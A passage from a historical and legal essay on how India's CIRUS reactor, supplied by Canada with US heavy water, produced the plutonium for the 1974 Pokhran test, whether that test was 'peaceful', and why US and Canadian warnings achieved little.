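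### The fuel letter of 1960

The 1956 agreement left the two governments to decide later where the reactor's fuel would come from, which gave Canada a chance to ask for better terms before CIRUS started up. On 6 February 1960, the Canadian High Commissioner in New Delhi described the result in a letter to the prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru. That April, Harry Williamson, a Canadian diplomat in Washington, showed the letter in confidence to an American official. The State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1960) records its contents.

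Canada would supply up to 100 fuel elements, and India would use them, and any plutonium made from them, only for peaceful purposes. The Indian Atomic Energy Commission would keep the records, inspect itself and count the fuel elements once a year. If Canada asked for a joint audit, the two sides would write the report together.

The audit would cover only plutonium from Canadian fuel. According to the letter, this was impossible because Indian and Canadian fuel elements would sit in the same reactor and nobody could tell which had produced the plutonium. India could instead offer Canada an equivalent amount at a fair market price. Canada also had first refusal on any plutonium that India did not want to keep, but this gave it no claim on plutonium that India did want.

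The American told Williamson he thought the Canadians had no safeguards. Williamson privately agreed that the terms were poor. He explained that the president of Canada's state reactor company had negotiated them with Homi Bhabha, the head of India's atomic energy programme, before the Canadian foreign ministry knew about it. Bhabha had even wanted to keep the arrangement from his own government. By the time safeguards came up, Canada was too committed to withdraw.

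Three days later Williamson offered a better defence. He said the 1956 agreement had no safeguards, so Canada could not impose them in a supplement. If Canada had refused to sign, he argued, the Indians would have finished the reactor alone and filled it with Indian fuel, and Canada's reputation would have suffered if the reactor then failed. The American replied that his own government tried to close such gaps in the next contract when it found them. His criticism of the letter was fair, but the United States had sold heavy water for the same reactor without any right of inspection.

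The letter's audit provisions soon mattered even less. By 1972, according to the intelligence estimate in Sisco's briefing, CIRUS was running on uranium mined in India. The only Canadian condition that still mattered was the 1956 promise, which applied to the reactor regardless of who supplied the fuel.

### Nine to twelve kilograms a year

This mattered in practice because CIRUS produced more than traces of plutonium. Engineers can estimate its plutonium output from the heat it gives off, measured in megawatt-days (one megawatt sustained for one day). Each megawatt-day requires the fission of about one gram of uranium-235. One neutron from each fission has to cause the next. Heavy water absorbs so few of the other neutrons that uranium-238 captures, on average, nearly one per fission and turns into plutonium. A reactor of this type therefore makes roughly one gram of plutonium per megawatt-day.

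A 40-megawatt reactor at full power all year produces 40 × 365 = 14,600 megawatt-days of heat and, at about one gram per megawatt-day, about 14.6 kilograms of plutonium. No reactor runs all the time, and at 60 to 80 per cent operation it would produce 8.8 to 11.7 kilograms. Dawn gives a slightly lower range of 6.6 to 10.5 kilograms at 50 to 80 per cent, or about 0.9 grams per megawatt-day.

A Canadian estimate from 1968 fits this calculation. Firstpost's *US was wary of India's nuclear programme even in 1960s* (2022), a report on declassified documents, says Canadian experts told American diplomats that India could produce up to 12 kilograms of plutonium a year if it wanted to. CIRUS would have had to run at about 82 per cent of capacity to make that much, so the figure is best read as a ceiling. Even at half that rate, India could have made enough for another device every year.

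After the test, Canadian officials told the US Embassy in Ottawa that the CIRUS reactor at Trombay had made an estimated 50 to 100 kilograms of weapons-grade plutonium in total. They thought the true figure was near the top of that range or above it. A total of 100 kilograms would average about 7 kilograms a year over the fourteen years since the reactor started up, which is roughly half its capacity and plausible for a research reactor. The one device tested in 1974 used only a small part of this plutonium.

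Plutonium becomes less suitable for weapons the longer the fuel stays in the reactor, because some of the plutonium-239 absorbs another neutron and becomes plutonium-240, which splits spontaneously and can set off a weapon's chain reaction too early. To make weapons-grade plutonium, operators therefore remove the fuel early. The Hindu reports from declassified papers that in May 1964, State Department analysts noticed India was changing the fuel at Trombay every six months. They thought this was short for normal research but ideal for making weapons-grade plutonium, though they had no evidence of any work on weapons.

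### What the power stations had that CIRUS lacked

Williamson had suggested that Canada recognised its mistake and would not repeat it, and the record supports this. A telegram in NonPro Archive's *Page 132 from FCO 371_149472* (2023) describes a memorandum in which Canada told the French foreign ministry that any Canadian firm selling a power station to India would have to obtain adequate safeguards. Canada also asked France not to undercut the other suppliers.

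India's first two nuclear power stations, at Tarapur and in Rajasthan, were both subject to inspection. The Tarapur agreement of August 1963 gave the United States the right to access and inspect nuclear material and equipment. India guaranteed that it would use the American fuel and equipment "solely for peaceful purposes" and not for any military purpose. According to Sisco's legal annex, this guarantee also covered the resulting plutonium and any further plutonium made with it. In January 1971 the IAEA took over the American inspection rights.

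India accepted these terms partly because of the money. *From the Peaceful Atom to the Peaceful Explosion*, a history of India's nuclear dealings with France, describes how India turned down a French offer without safeguards because the American reactors came with a loan. The loan was about $73 million, repayable over thirty years. The United States also agreed to supply enriched uranium for twenty-five years, which gave it a continuing hold over Tarapur but not over CIRUS, which ran on natural uranium that India could mine itself.

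Canada supplied the first Rajasthan reactor under a 1963 agreement, and the IAEA later took over inspections there. In the text published by the IAEA, India agreed to use the station's nuclear material "only for peaceful purposes", and Canada made the same promise about its Douglas Point station. The Rajasthan reactor also used some American heavy water, and the United States obtained safeguards over the plutonium produced while that water was in use, for up to five years.

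The power station agreements defined peaceful purposes no better than the CIRUS agreement did. The Wisconsin Project's *Stopping the Indian Bomb* blames the lack of inspection at CIRUS for India's ability to test a bomb made from the reactor's plutonium and call it peaceful. The lack of inspection explains how India could take the plutonium unnoticed, but inspectors could not have settled what the promise of peaceful use meant. They could only have reported that plutonium had moved, and the argument over the promise's meaning would then have taken place before the explosion.

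### The argument before the test

Canada and the United States knew well before 1974 that India read the promise differently. Trivedi had defended peaceful explosions in Geneva in 1967. Canadian inspectors who visited CIRUS in June 1968 were worried by what they found. They told American diplomats that operators had removed fuel after so little irradiation that the plutonium would be weapons-grade. The State Department's *Indian Nuclear Program* (1968) shows that Washington followed up in July by telling its embassy in Ottawa to ask about a Canadian inspection in Rajasthan that June, but not to reveal what a Canadian diplomat had said in New Delhi.

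By September 1970, statements by Indira Gandhi and by Vikram Sarabhai, who then ran India's atomic energy programme, seemed to officials in Washington to lean strongly towards a peaceful explosion. The officials were not sure that India understood the American position, so the State Department told its embassy to make it clear in a telegram of 31 October, *GOI's PNE's Intentions* (1970). The Department also worried that if India used the plutonium for an explosion and Washington had never objected, India could later use that silence as a legal argument against it.

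The American government delivered its objection to the Indian Atomic Energy Commission in Bombay on 16 November 1970, in an aide-memoire, a note that diplomats leave behind to record what they have said. Some accounts, including the State Department's *Indian Nuclear Intentions*, date the warning to October, probably because the instructions went out that month.

The aide-memoire repeats Fisher's technical argument from the NPT negotiations and concludes that developing a peaceful device is "tantamount to the development of nuclear weapons". The American government applied this to each agreement. It understood the Tarapur agreement to forbid research on nuclear explosives, whatever their stated use. It also would not accept a peaceful explosive made with CIRUS plutonium as research into, or use of, atomic energy for peaceful purposes.

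Indian officials replied that they did not intend to develop nuclear weapons, but they claimed the freedom to use nuclear technology "for any peaceful purposes". The National Security Archive's *Canada "Unsettled" by 1968 Discovery that India Might be Developing "Nuclear Device"* confirms that they meant this to include explosives. Indian officials had already told the Americans that building canals or reservoirs with nuclear explosives would not violate their promise.

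In October 1971 Canadian Prime Minister Pierre Trudeau wrote to Indira Gandhi that Canada would have to reassess its nuclear cooperation with India if India used Canadian-supplied material or facilities to develop a nuclear explosive device. Gandhi answered that the obligations were mutual and that neither government could vary them alone. She saw no need to interpret the agreements in a particular way to deal with a hypothetical case. She did not accept Trudeau's reading of the agreements, and she avoided saying whether India planned a test.

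### The case that India broke its word

A government that supplies a plutonium-producing reactor on condition of peaceful use mainly wants to avoid helping the recipient make a bomb. If the recipient may turn the plutonium into an explosive as long as it announces a civil purpose, the condition rules out little except an openly declared weapons programme. Lawyers are usually reluctant to read a clause in a way that gives it so little effect.

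The word "only" supports this reading. Even if India sincerely wanted to learn how to excavate harbours, the plutonium would also have served a military purpose. The 1972 intelligence estimate called a limited weapons capability an "inescapable by-product" of such a test.

India could object that if every military by-product broke the promise, it would have been in breach soon after CIRUS started up. Scientists who run a research reactor and separate its plutonium also learn skills they could use to make weapons, and Canada had agreed to help with the reactor. This is a serious objection, but a finished explosive is much closer to a weapon than stored plutonium is.

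The suppliers could also point out that in 1956 "the peaceful atom" meant electricity, medicine and research reactors. The United States did not set up Plowshare until 1957, so the people who negotiated the CIRUS agreement had little reason to think the phrase included explosions. By 1974 India could not claim to be surprised by the objection, because both suppliers had already stated it to its government in writing.

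### The case that it did not

India's defenders can point out that the promise concerned purposes, and that the negotiators could have prohibited a type of device but did not. In ordinary usage the opposite of a peaceful purpose is a military one, and India had used "peaceful" that way long before its test. An Indian note to Washington from 1960, now in the National Security Archive, contrasts peaceful uses of the atom with its use for "warlike purposes". In that sense, using a nuclear explosive to dig a reservoir is peaceful even if the same device could destroy a city.

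Both superpowers also called their own nuclear explosions peaceful, and the NPT refers to "peaceful applications of nuclear explosions". The Atomic Energy Commission, which had sold India the heavy water, also ran Plowshare. If it signed the heavy water contract in 1960, it had been running Plowshare for almost three years and could have excluded explosions in a few words, though the omission is easier to excuse if it signed in 1956, before the programme began. Canada's fuel letter certainly dates from 1960, and it repeated the old phrase without excluding explosions.

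The suppliers missed another chance to define the phrase in 1971, when the IAEA's Rajasthan agreement kept the undefined promise even though they knew by then exactly how India read it. A much later agreement between the two countries, published by the Government of India (2023), covers cooperation for "peaceful and non-explosive purposes". The added words show how easily the earlier negotiators could have avoided the dispute, but they don't prove that the old phrase allowed explosions, since negotiators often add words simply to end an argument.

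The aide-memoire's legal arguments were weaker than its technical ones. The American government said that any other reading would be inconsistent with its duties under the NPT and the US Atomic Energy Act. But India had not joined the NPT, and an American statute does not determine what an Indian promise means. In a note attached to Sisco's briefing, the State Department's lawyers advised that American undertakings in the NPT could not change American obligations to India under the two countries' nuclear agreements, because India was not a party to the NPT. By the same reasoning, the treaty could not enlarge India's obligations either.

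India had also been fairly open about its interpretation. *Indian Nuclear Explosion* (Schneider, 1974), a State Department telegram written on the day of the test, reviewed Indian officials' earlier statements and found "no dissimulation". The officials had said that studies were under way, but not what India would do. Gandhi said in May 1973 that the studies covered the ecological and geological aspects of nuclear explosives. This counts against an accusation of lying, but doesn't show that India's interpretation was correct.

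India's defence works only if the purpose of the test really was peaceful. If Gandhi's government mainly wanted to show that it could build a weapon, it broke the promise even as India understood it. Whether a test meets a purpose-based definition is a question of fact, but the government that ran the test knows most about its purpose and has strong reasons to describe it favourably.

### Could the suppliers decide what the promise meant?

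A supplier cannot normally change an agreement by announcing an interpretation fourteen years later. The usual rules for interpreting treaties are in the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties of 1969. It was not yet in force in 1974, and India has never joined it, but it largely restates older custom on this point. Interpreters begin with the ordinary meaning of the words, in their context and in the light of the treaty's object and purpose. They also consider later agreements between the parties about the meaning, and later practice that shows such an agreement, but a note from one government that the other rejects is neither.

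So neither the aide-memoire nor Trudeau's letter bound India. Gandhi was legally right that one side could not change the agreements unilaterally, but she assumed that the suppliers wanted to change them, while they believed they were explaining what the agreements had always meant. If they were right about the original meaning, India's refusal to accept it made no difference, though neither side could settle that meaning on its own.

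The warnings did have some legal value. They prevented India from arguing that the suppliers had accepted its reading by staying silent, the argument the State Department had feared. They also gave notice that cooperation might end. India's replies protected its own position in the same way. No court ruled on the dispute.

The suppliers' reading seems better, mainly because a peaceful-use condition on plutonium has little point if it permits a working nuclear explosive. But someone could honestly have rejected that reading in 1974, because the suppliers had chosen a phrase with two plausible meanings and kept using it after learning that India preferred the other meaning.

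In practice, Canada and the United States could enforce their interpretation only by withholding something India still needed. Sisco's legal annex concluded that if India breached the CIRUS promise, the only significant response under the nuclear agreements would be to stop sending enriched uranium to Tarapur. This could have deprived India of up to 400 megawatts of electricity unless France or the Soviet Union supplied the fuel. But India might then have refused to repay the $73 million loan and another $15 million it owed for the first fuel. The American lawyers also thought that if the plutonium had not come from a reactor built with American help, the United States would have no legal basis for stopping the fuel.

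### Washington and its heavy water

The explosion was therefore awkward for the American government. In his telegram on the day of the test, Schneider recalled the 1970 aide-memoire and observed that if the plutonium came from CIRUS, as officials assumed, the United States had a problem with India. Pursuing that problem would draw attention to the American part in running the reactor.

Some American officials blamed Canada. *Cirus reactor's role in a U.S.-India nuclear agreement* recounts that an official told its writer, who was then investigating the weapons potential of American nuclear exports, that the test was "a Canadian problem, not ours". The official mentioned the Canadian reactor but left out the heavy water. According to Artistes pour la Paix's *Canada's plutonium mishap in India was 50 years ago this week*, Secretary of State Henry Kissinger also publicly blamed a Canadian reactor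 that lacked proper safeguards.

The investigator says he needed two years to discover the American role, and he calls the omission a cover-up. The official certainly misled him, but the government could hardly have kept the heavy water secret. In the Atomic Energy Commission's *Staff Paper on NSSM 156* (1974), a memorandum of 12 August, a senior official wrote that the American supply was widely known and that the Canadians had mentioned it publicly several times since the test.

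He wanted to confront India about it. He argued that the aide-memoire had warned India against what it now seemed to have done, and that letting this pass would undermine the principle Washington was asking other countries to accept. But he wrote of clarifying the "use, or non-use" of the American heavy water, so officials had apparently not ruled out that India had made the plutonium without it. He also recommended waiting, because the United States was seeking assurances that India would not use plutonium from Tarapur in explosives, and he did not want an argument about CIRUS to interfere.

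## What did India do in May 1974, and was it peaceful?

Even by India's own interpretation of its promises, the 1974 test broke them unless it served a civil purpose. Indian officials had been naming such purposes for almost ten years, starting during a debate about whether India should build the bomb.

### Bhabha's price list

China exploded its first nuclear device on 16 October 1964. Eight days later, Homi Bhabha said in a radio address that a stockpile of 50 atomic bombs would cost under 100 million rupees, then about $21 million, and that 50 two-megaton hydrogen bombs would cost about $31 million. *Ploughshares and Swords* (Sarkar 2022), a history of India's nuclear programme, traces these figures to an American paper on peaceful explosions presented in Geneva that September. At the US Atomic Energy Commission's Plowshare price, 50 two-megaton explosions would cost $30 million. Bhabha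 had apparently presented this price as the cost of an Indian arsenal, though it was for a civil engineering service from a country that already had its reactors, weapons laboratories and test site.

In January 1965 he privately told Jerome Wiesner, a former science adviser to President Kennedy, that he could make and test one crude device for about $10 million, whereas his public figure worked out to roughly $420,000 a bomb. A first device always costs far more than later copies, but people who heard only the public figure had no way of knowing how much more.

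Members of parliament who wanted the bomb used the radio figures against the prime minister, Lal Bahadur Shastri, who opposed it on moral grounds and because India was poor. Most speakers at a meeting of his Congress party in early November favoured building a bomb. On 27 November the Jana Sangh, a right-wing opposition party, moved that the government manufacture nuclear weapons. Shastri defeated the motion but made a concession, telling parliament that Bhabha wanted to develop nuclear devices as far as possible so that India could use them for peaceful purposes. Abraham and Ramana, two critics of the Indian nuclear programme writing fifty years after the test, quote him on digging "big tunnels" and clearing away mountains.

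Shastri did not say whether any work would start, and the *Times of India* reported the next day that he had held firm against the bomb. But scientists at Trombay began a "Study of Nuclear Explosions for Peaceful Purposes" that same month. CIA analysts considered the study a political compromise, because Shastri could say that his policy had not changed and supporters of the bomb would not feel they had lost a year. The timing supports the analysts' view, since the project started within six weeks of the Chinese test and came out of a debate about weapons.

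Bhabha may have been sincerely interested in the engineering as well. Wiesner, whom the American government had sent to assess India's capabilities and intentions, reported that Bhabha was particularly keen on using nuclear explosions to make harbours and reservoirs. Wiesner suggested that the United States should help, and one AEC official was willing to consider it before arms control experts in Washington rejected the idea. On the same trip, Wiesner found that several Indian policymakers wanted a deterrent against China, and that some had a vague idea of laying nuclear mines along the border.

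Officials in the Johnson administration saw a danger that India could develop a weapon and describe the work as a civil programme like the American one. They called this the "Plowshare loophole". Sarkar's account shows that Washington had done much to create it. The AEC had publicised Plowshare and later shared technical results through the IAEA, so American officials could hardly tell India that nobody would want a nuclear explosive for engineering.

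In January 1967, Glenn Seaborg told Vikram Sarabhai that Washington considered developing a peaceful explosive the same as developing a weapon. Sarabhai answered that the planned non-proliferation treaty should not stop countries from developing one. By Sarkar's account, Seaborg conceded that countries would keep the legal right to develop peaceful explosives. In the end, only those that stayed out of the treaty kept that right.

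### Sarabhai's doubts

Shastri and Bhabha died within two weeks of each other in January 1966. Sarabhai, a physicist who also ran the space programme, took over atomic energy. Many writers say he held back the explosives work on principle because he followed Mahatma Gandhi's philosophy of non-violence. Sarkar thinks he worried mainly about money, since the explosives group and his rockets drew on the same budget, and about foreign partners, who might stop helping with the rockets if they suspected a weapons programme.

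His own words and decisions mostly support her. In June 1966 he told visiting American scientists that India could not sign away its right to defend itself, although its policy was against nuclear weapons for the time being. He also wondered aloud about blocking the Himalayan passes with radioactive waste. A Harvard chemist pointed out that the passes slope towards India, so melting snow could carry the waste into Indian rivers. He later accepted a French invitation to watch nuclear weapons tests in the Pacific.

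Late in 1968 Sarabhai approved PURNIMA, a small experimental reactor fuelled with plutonium and based on a Soviet design. Its builders could use it to measure how long a neutron survives in plutonium before a nucleus absorbs it, and how well different materials reflect escaping neutrons back into the core. Bomb designers need those measurements, and so do engineers working on fast breeder reactors, which make more fuel than they use. India was planning to build a fast breeder with French help. P. K. Iyengar, who led the design of PURNIMA, later said it had helped his colleagues calculate how the core of a bomb behaves under compression.

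The explosives group paid for PURNIMA outside the official atomic energy budget. This hid the reactor from government planners and foreign intelligence, and may have kept Sarabhai from interfering. He does not appear to have been a pacifist, but his scientists evidently did not count on his support.

### A decision without a document

Sarabhai died on 30 December 1971, two weeks after India defeated Pakistan in the war that created Bangladesh. Homi Sethna, the engineer who had built the plutonium plant at Trombay, succeeded him. Raja Ramanna, a physicist, took over the research centre there. Both had worked on nuclear explosions under Bhabha and wanted a test.

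Indira Gandhi gave her approval in the autumn of 1972. George Perkovich's *India's Nuclear Bomb* dates it to about September. Nobody has found a document that records the decision, and there may never have been one. Abraham and Ramana point to a documentary film in which Ramanna explains that the planners avoided writing decisions down, to prevent leaks. Historians therefore have to infer Gandhi's reasons from her actions and from what the people around her wrote.

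The date of Gandhi's decision still weakens a popular explanation of the test. The American ambassador, Daniel Patrick Moynihan, thought she had wanted to distract the country from its economic troubles and from a national railway strike that began on 8 May 1974. But in 1972 she was at the height of her power, after winning a war and a series of elections. The scientists had planned to fire the device in February 1974, but in January the army engineers digging the shaft struck water and had to start again elsewhere, and the neutron source that would start the chain reaction was not ready until early May. The strike cannot explain her decision, though it may have made her less inclined to call off the test.

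Sarkar instead thinks Gandhi's circle probably wanted the test to coincide with India's takeover of Sikkim, a small Himalayan kingdom on the Chinese border, which held its first general election in April 1974. India did prepare for both at the same time, but this evidence is circumstantial, and the flooded shaft and the late neutron source are enough to explain why the test slipped from February to May.

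### The explosion and the explanation

The scientists detonated the device at 8.05 a.m. on 18 May 1974, a little over 100 metres beneath the desert at Pokhran in Rajasthan. It was an implosion device like the American bomb dropped on Nagasaki, with a shell of conventional explosive that squeezed a core of about six kilograms of plutonium from the CIRUS reactor. India announced a yield of 12 kilotons. Most later estimates are between 8 and 12, though some outside analysts used seismic records to estimate only 4 to 6. The difference matters little in judging the test's purpose, because even a 4-kiloton explosion could devastate the centre of a city.

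At ten o'clock India's foreign secretary, Kewal Singh, gave the news to David Schneider, the chargé running the American embassy in Moynihan's absence. Schneider recorded the conversation in *Telegram 6591 From the Embassy in India to the Department of State*. Singh said India had exploded an implosion device to keep up with the technology of peaceful nuclear energy, "for such purposes as mining and earth moving". He said India remained absolutely committed against military use.

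Schneider answered that the news would come as a considerable shock in Washington, as the US government did not believe anyone could tell a peaceful explosion from a military one. Singh repeated his assurance and mentioned large possibilities for extracting minerals. He said India had stayed out of the NPT because the treaty discriminated against countries without nuclear weapons, and that India lacked the economic capability for military use. Shastri had made much the same economic argument in 1964, when Bhabha was telling the country how cheap bombs would be.

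Singh had not mentioned oil, but other officials soon did. Within days Sethna was calling the test an experiment in extracting oil and gas, and he suggested that larger hydrogen devices might be used to get oil out of shale. This was a timely reason to give because the price of oil had risen sharply the previous winter.

### How good was the civil case?

India's stated aims were not absurd in 1974. Both superpowers had recently carried out civil nuclear explosions, and India had minerals and a serious shortage of oil.

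India also published results, as it had promised. In January 1975 Ramanna and his colleague R. Chidambaram presented a paper to an IAEA technical meeting in Vienna on peaceful explosions. They reported that the ground above the device had risen into a dome 170 metres across and 34 metres high, then fallen back to leave a crater 47 metres in radius and 10 metres deep. They said no radioactivity had reached the atmosphere, a claim no outsider could check. They thought the promising uses in Indian conditions were stimulating oil reservoirs and mining metals other than iron. Sarkar (2012), in *India's Nuclear Limbo as a Normative Challenge to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Regime*, considers the Vienna paper India's reply to the foreign governments that had condemned the test.

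The depth of the shaft gives some physical support to Singh's phrase about earth moving, but less to any aim involving oil or gas. Gasbuggy, the first American gas experiment, took place about 1,300 metres down, where the gas was. An oil engineer would learn very little from an explosion at 100 metres in dry desert. That depth is much closer to the 111 metres of Schooner, the American cratering shot of 1968, and an excavator would want to know how the ground heaves and settles. But a shallow shaft was also the easiest kind for an army regiment that had never dug one before, and any team testing its first bomb would probably have measured the ground as well.

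The civil case is much weaker on what happened before and after the test. While the army was digging in 1973, villagers near Pokhran heard that the state oil commission was looking for oil there. The commission was the agency with the most obvious use for a peaceful nuclear explosion. But in August 1974, three months after the test, the minister of state for petroleum told parliament that the commission was studying the published literature on using nuclear explosions for oil exploration, and that the technology was still experimental.

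India never carried out a nuclear explosion for an engineering project. That alone does not prove that its interest in such projects was insincere, since the Americans also gave up on them after spending far more. But India kept defending the category of peaceful explosions after it had stopped doing anything with it. In July 1977 its representatives argued at the IAEA that the nuclear powers should supply peaceful explosions to every member of the Agency, including countries outside the NPT. By then the Indian government seems to have cared more about the right to such explosions than about using them.

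### How good is the evidence for a bomb?

The device's design is weaker evidence of a weapons test than people who cite it often suggest. A plutonium implosion device is a natural first step for a country that has plutonium and no enriched uranium, whatever it wants the explosion for. Two laboratories of the defence research organisation helped with the high explosives and detonators, but that is also weak evidence, because the Livermore weapons laboratory designed Plowshare's explosives. The device was very different from the clean thermonuclear charges that American and Soviet engineers wanted for excavation, so if India's scientists meant to dig canals, they had years of further development ahead of them, and probably more tests.

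The secrecy is also ambiguous. By Perkovich's account, the defence minister learned of the test only days ahead and the foreign minister about 48 hours ahead. India could have invited observers under the IAEA's guidelines to help persuade the world that the test was civil, but it invited none. But the Soviet Union had said nothing about its own civil explosions for years, and India had a practical reason to keep quiet. Canada and the United States had both objected in advance and might have stopped their nuclear help before the test instead of after it.

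Indian government papers show that some officials saw nuclear weapons as a response to China. In November 1964, officials in the foreign ministry's China division wrote that India's only option was "some kind of a counterblast to the Chinese bomb". Their superiors rejected this. In April 1967, Gandhi wrote to the French president, Charles de Gaulle, that the military threat from China was too serious for India to give up the possibility of developing nuclear weapons. She did not mention using nuclear explosions to build harbours as a reason for staying out of the NPT.

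The missile projects are evidence of military interest closer to the time of the test. According to Sarkar, the head of defence research, Basanti Dulal Nagchaudhuri, told a small group in November 1970 to plan a long-range ballistic missile because Gandhi wanted one. He said she believed they should prepare for a nuclear explosion so that "all the pieces fell in line". The missile, known as Project Valiant, was to carry nuclear warheads. In June 1972 he asked for 160 million rupees, about $21 million, to develop it. The cabinet refused, and Gandhi paid for it from her discretionary funds. Nagchaudhuri's organisation then divided the money into portions of 500,000 rupees, each small enough to approve without asking anyone else.

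She approved the nuclear test a few months later. Only Nagchaudhuri's account connects the remark about the pieces to Gandhi, but the funding is stronger evidence. She overruled her cabinet to fund a missile for nuclear warheads, so she was thinking about nuclear weapons, even if she had not decided to build any.

In 1997, Ramanna himself admitted to the Press Trust of India news agency, "The Pokhran test was a bomb, I can tell you now." He compared the device to a gun, which is a gun whether one shoots at a person or at the ground, and said the test had been "not all that peaceful".

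Ramanna's testimony is important because he led the team that built the device and was one of the two scientists who presented it in Vienna as a civil experiment. His comparison with a gun only repeats the old American point that the device is the same whatever its purpose, but his words "not all that peaceful" are about the purpose. They are good evidence of how the scientists understood their work, but weaker evidence about Gandhi, who made the decision, because she had died thirteen years earlier and Ramanna was speaking when many Indians were openly calling for a nuclear arsenal.

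### A bomb, but no arsenal

India's conduct after 1974 is hard to explain if Gandhi wanted nuclear weapons as soon as possible. NATO analysts estimated that India could have a weapon within six to twelve months of the test, but Sarkar's 2012 paper places the decision to begin a weapons programme in about 1988 or 1989. India did not test another nuclear device until 1998.

Joshi (2015), in *The Imagined Arsenal*, looked for military plans in the papers of Gandhi's advisers and found surprisingly few. In May 1973, when work on the test was under way, a committee that included the defence secretary and the chairman of the chiefs of staff reported on India's defence needs for the next five years. The committee ruled out a Chinese nuclear attack. The chiefs of staff reassessed threats in May and June 1974 and did not mention the test.

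India's finance and defence ministries, the two that most needed to know whether the country now had a nuclear deterrent, disagreed about it. In December 1974 the finance ministry turned down a request for more defence money, partly on the ground that Pakistan would have to consider the possibility of India dropping a small nuclear weapon on it. The defence ministry was appalled and replied in January that India had neither a tactical nuclear weapon nor a means of delivering one. It later told the cabinet's political committee that the "nuclear blast" played "no part whatsoever" in defence preparations. Joshi points out that each ministry was arguing for its own budget, so neither was disinterested. But they could not easily have had this argument if the prime minister's office had given them a plan for nuclear weapons.

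Joshi also finds no ballistic missile in the defence plans of the period. This is weak evidence against accounts of Project Valiant, because officials had broken up its budget so that planners would not notice it. The missile failed because the laboratory lacked the equipment and the skills. In July 1975 P. N. Haksar, one of Gandhi's closest advisers, wrote of his "sense of horror" at the state of missile and aircraft development.

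Aircraft were no more promising. The air force had British Canberra bombers that might have carried a nuclear weapon, but it planned to retire them by the early 1980s. It asked for a replacement that could drop cluster bombs and break up runways, and India chose the Anglo-French Jaguar in 1978. Defence scientists tested the Jaguar as a nuclear bomber in the early 1980s and found that the weapon's container hung too close to the ground. Some Indian scientists were therefore working on delivery several years before the date Sarkar gives for the weapons decision.

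India could have used a nuclear explosive without a missile or a bomber. NATO analysts noted that India could bury devices near the Chinese border with little further development, much as Wiesner's hosts had imagined in 1965. There is no sign that India buried any.

Some of the restraint may have been involuntary. The Trombay reprocessing plant had been malfunctioning, and plutonium was so scarce before the test that the scientists shut down the PURNIMA reactor to save its fuel. A country in that position cannot build many bombs quickly. The shortage could explain two or three years of restraint, but it less easily explains more than a decade.

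All of this fits better with a third reading, that Gandhi wanted to prove India could make a bomb and leave open whether it would. Her advisers had been recommending something similar for years. In May 1967 her principal secretary, L. K. Jha, advised against building nuclear weapons for the present, because of the cost and because he doubted that China would use its own even in a full-scale war. But he also said that India should not "tie our hands in perpetuity", whatever guarantees other countries offered, and that it should work on missiles in the meantime. A peaceful explosion suited this advice because India would learn to make a device without announcing a change of policy or openly abandoning its promises to Canada and the United States.

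Indian officials' statements support the same conclusion. In 1966 Trivedi had suggested to the American visitors that a country could satisfy its desire for prestige by distinguishing a "nuclear power" from a "nuclear weapons power". Ten days after the test, Gandhi called India "a nuclear country", but not a nuclear weapons country. India also took care to keep the option of another explosion. When France tried to renegotiate its nuclear contracts after the test, India refused to promise not to use French-supplied material in a future one.

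The obvious weakness of this reading is that almost any behaviour can look like keeping an option open. If India had built ten bombs in 1976, someone would say that it had exercised the option, and if it had dismantled the project, that it had let the option lapse. The reading does rule out two other explanations, though. Gandhi's government hid a nuclear missile project from its own planners, which it would not have done if it had wanted only to mine and dig. Nor had it decided to arm, because it would then have given its defence ministry something to work with. The reading could still be wrong about Gandhi, who left no record of her reasons and may have cared more about India's standing in the world than about any future arsenal.

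If this is right, the test was not peaceful in the sense India's promises required. A government that explodes a device mainly to learn whether it can make a bomb has a military purpose, even if it hopes never to build one. Some of the scientists probably had a genuine interest in the engineering, but nothing suggests that Gandhi would have approved the test for mining alone. The foreign critics who expected an arsenal within a year or so were also wrong.

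Later governments moved towards weapons slowly. A large missile programme began in 1983, and work on the weapons sped up later in the decade. On 11 and 13 May 1998 India exploded five more devices at Pokhran. This time, as Abraham and Ramana note, the government referred openly to "a weaponised nuclear programme" in its official statement.

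## Why did the warnings before the test lead to so little?

American intelligence officers had expected for years that India would call any nuclear test peaceful. Richelson (2006), in *U.S. Intelligence and the Indian Bomb*, describes an October 1965 estimate that India might present an underground test as peaceful. In March 1966 the State Department asked its embassy in New Delhi to report possible signs of test site construction in remote areas. The May 1974 explosion still surprised Washington.

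A permitted category can make this kind of surprise more likely. Bomb components in a laboratory would show a breach in a non-nuclear country bound by the NPT, whatever its government meant to do with them, but not in India, which openly claimed the right to peaceful explosions. For a long time, scientists who were only studying the subject would do much the same work as scientists preparing a test. An analyst who thought the two explanations equally likely would have no reason to change that view after learning of work that both predicted equally well. To do better, the analyst would have had to find out what Indira Gandhi had decided, and she told very few people.

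In September 1970, the State Department (1970) told the New Delhi embassy it was not clear whether India's work had gone beyond an "early study stage" to a concrete programme for developing explosives.

### Two years of estimates

Around the start of 1972, secret sources began reporting that a test was close. Some expected it that month and others later in the year. The State Department's Bureau of Intelligence and Research (INR) reviewed the reports on 14 January, in a note that the National Security Archive has published. INR's analysts thought India could make 20 to 30 weapons and could easily test one somewhere like an abandoned mine, where it would be hard to find. They added that Washington gave a "relatively modest priority" to collecting the relevant intelligence, so an Indian effort to hide the preparations "may well succeed".

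A week later the embassy replied that a test was unlikely within weeks, but that it saw "straws" pointing to one eventually. One was the Indian government's public acknowledgment that it was working on how to test safely underground. A country bound by the NPT would have come close to admitting a violation by saying this. But India was not bound by the treaty, and the work fitted a policy it had already announced, which is probably one reason the embassy gave the statement so little weight.

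INR went further on 23 February. Its analysts thought it "entirely possible" that India had already assembled one or more devices, but even proof of a finished device would not have shown what Gandhi intended. They considered a decision to test unlikely in the next few months and thought she might put it off for several years.

In March, American diplomats in Ottawa consulted the Canadians, who knew the Indian scientists well. James Lorne Gray, a senior Canadian nuclear official who had recently visited India, said there was "no chance" of a test while Gandhi and Homi Sethna were in office, and that preparing one would take three or four years. Gray had been talking to Sethna, who in fact wanted a test, and the embassy's science attaché suspected that Sethna had misled Gray. Other Canadian officials thought India needed a year at most. They recalled that a "blackout" of statistics on Indian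 plutonium production about eighteen months earlier had led to Trudeau's warning. On the day of the test, Schneider recalled in a telegram a Canadian opinion from 1972 that India could easily divert enough material for a first device and pass it off as scrap or processing losses.

Canada officially held that it had no evidence India intended to test. A Canadian diplomat told the State Department that India was keeping its options open and that it would be "impossible" for India to go ahead without giving some sign. INR had said nearly the opposite in January. The British also thought India could test but saw no sign that it had decided to. In April the Canadians asked for information on the reports behind the January alarm. The State Department refused, but told them that the reports were consistent and seemed reliable.

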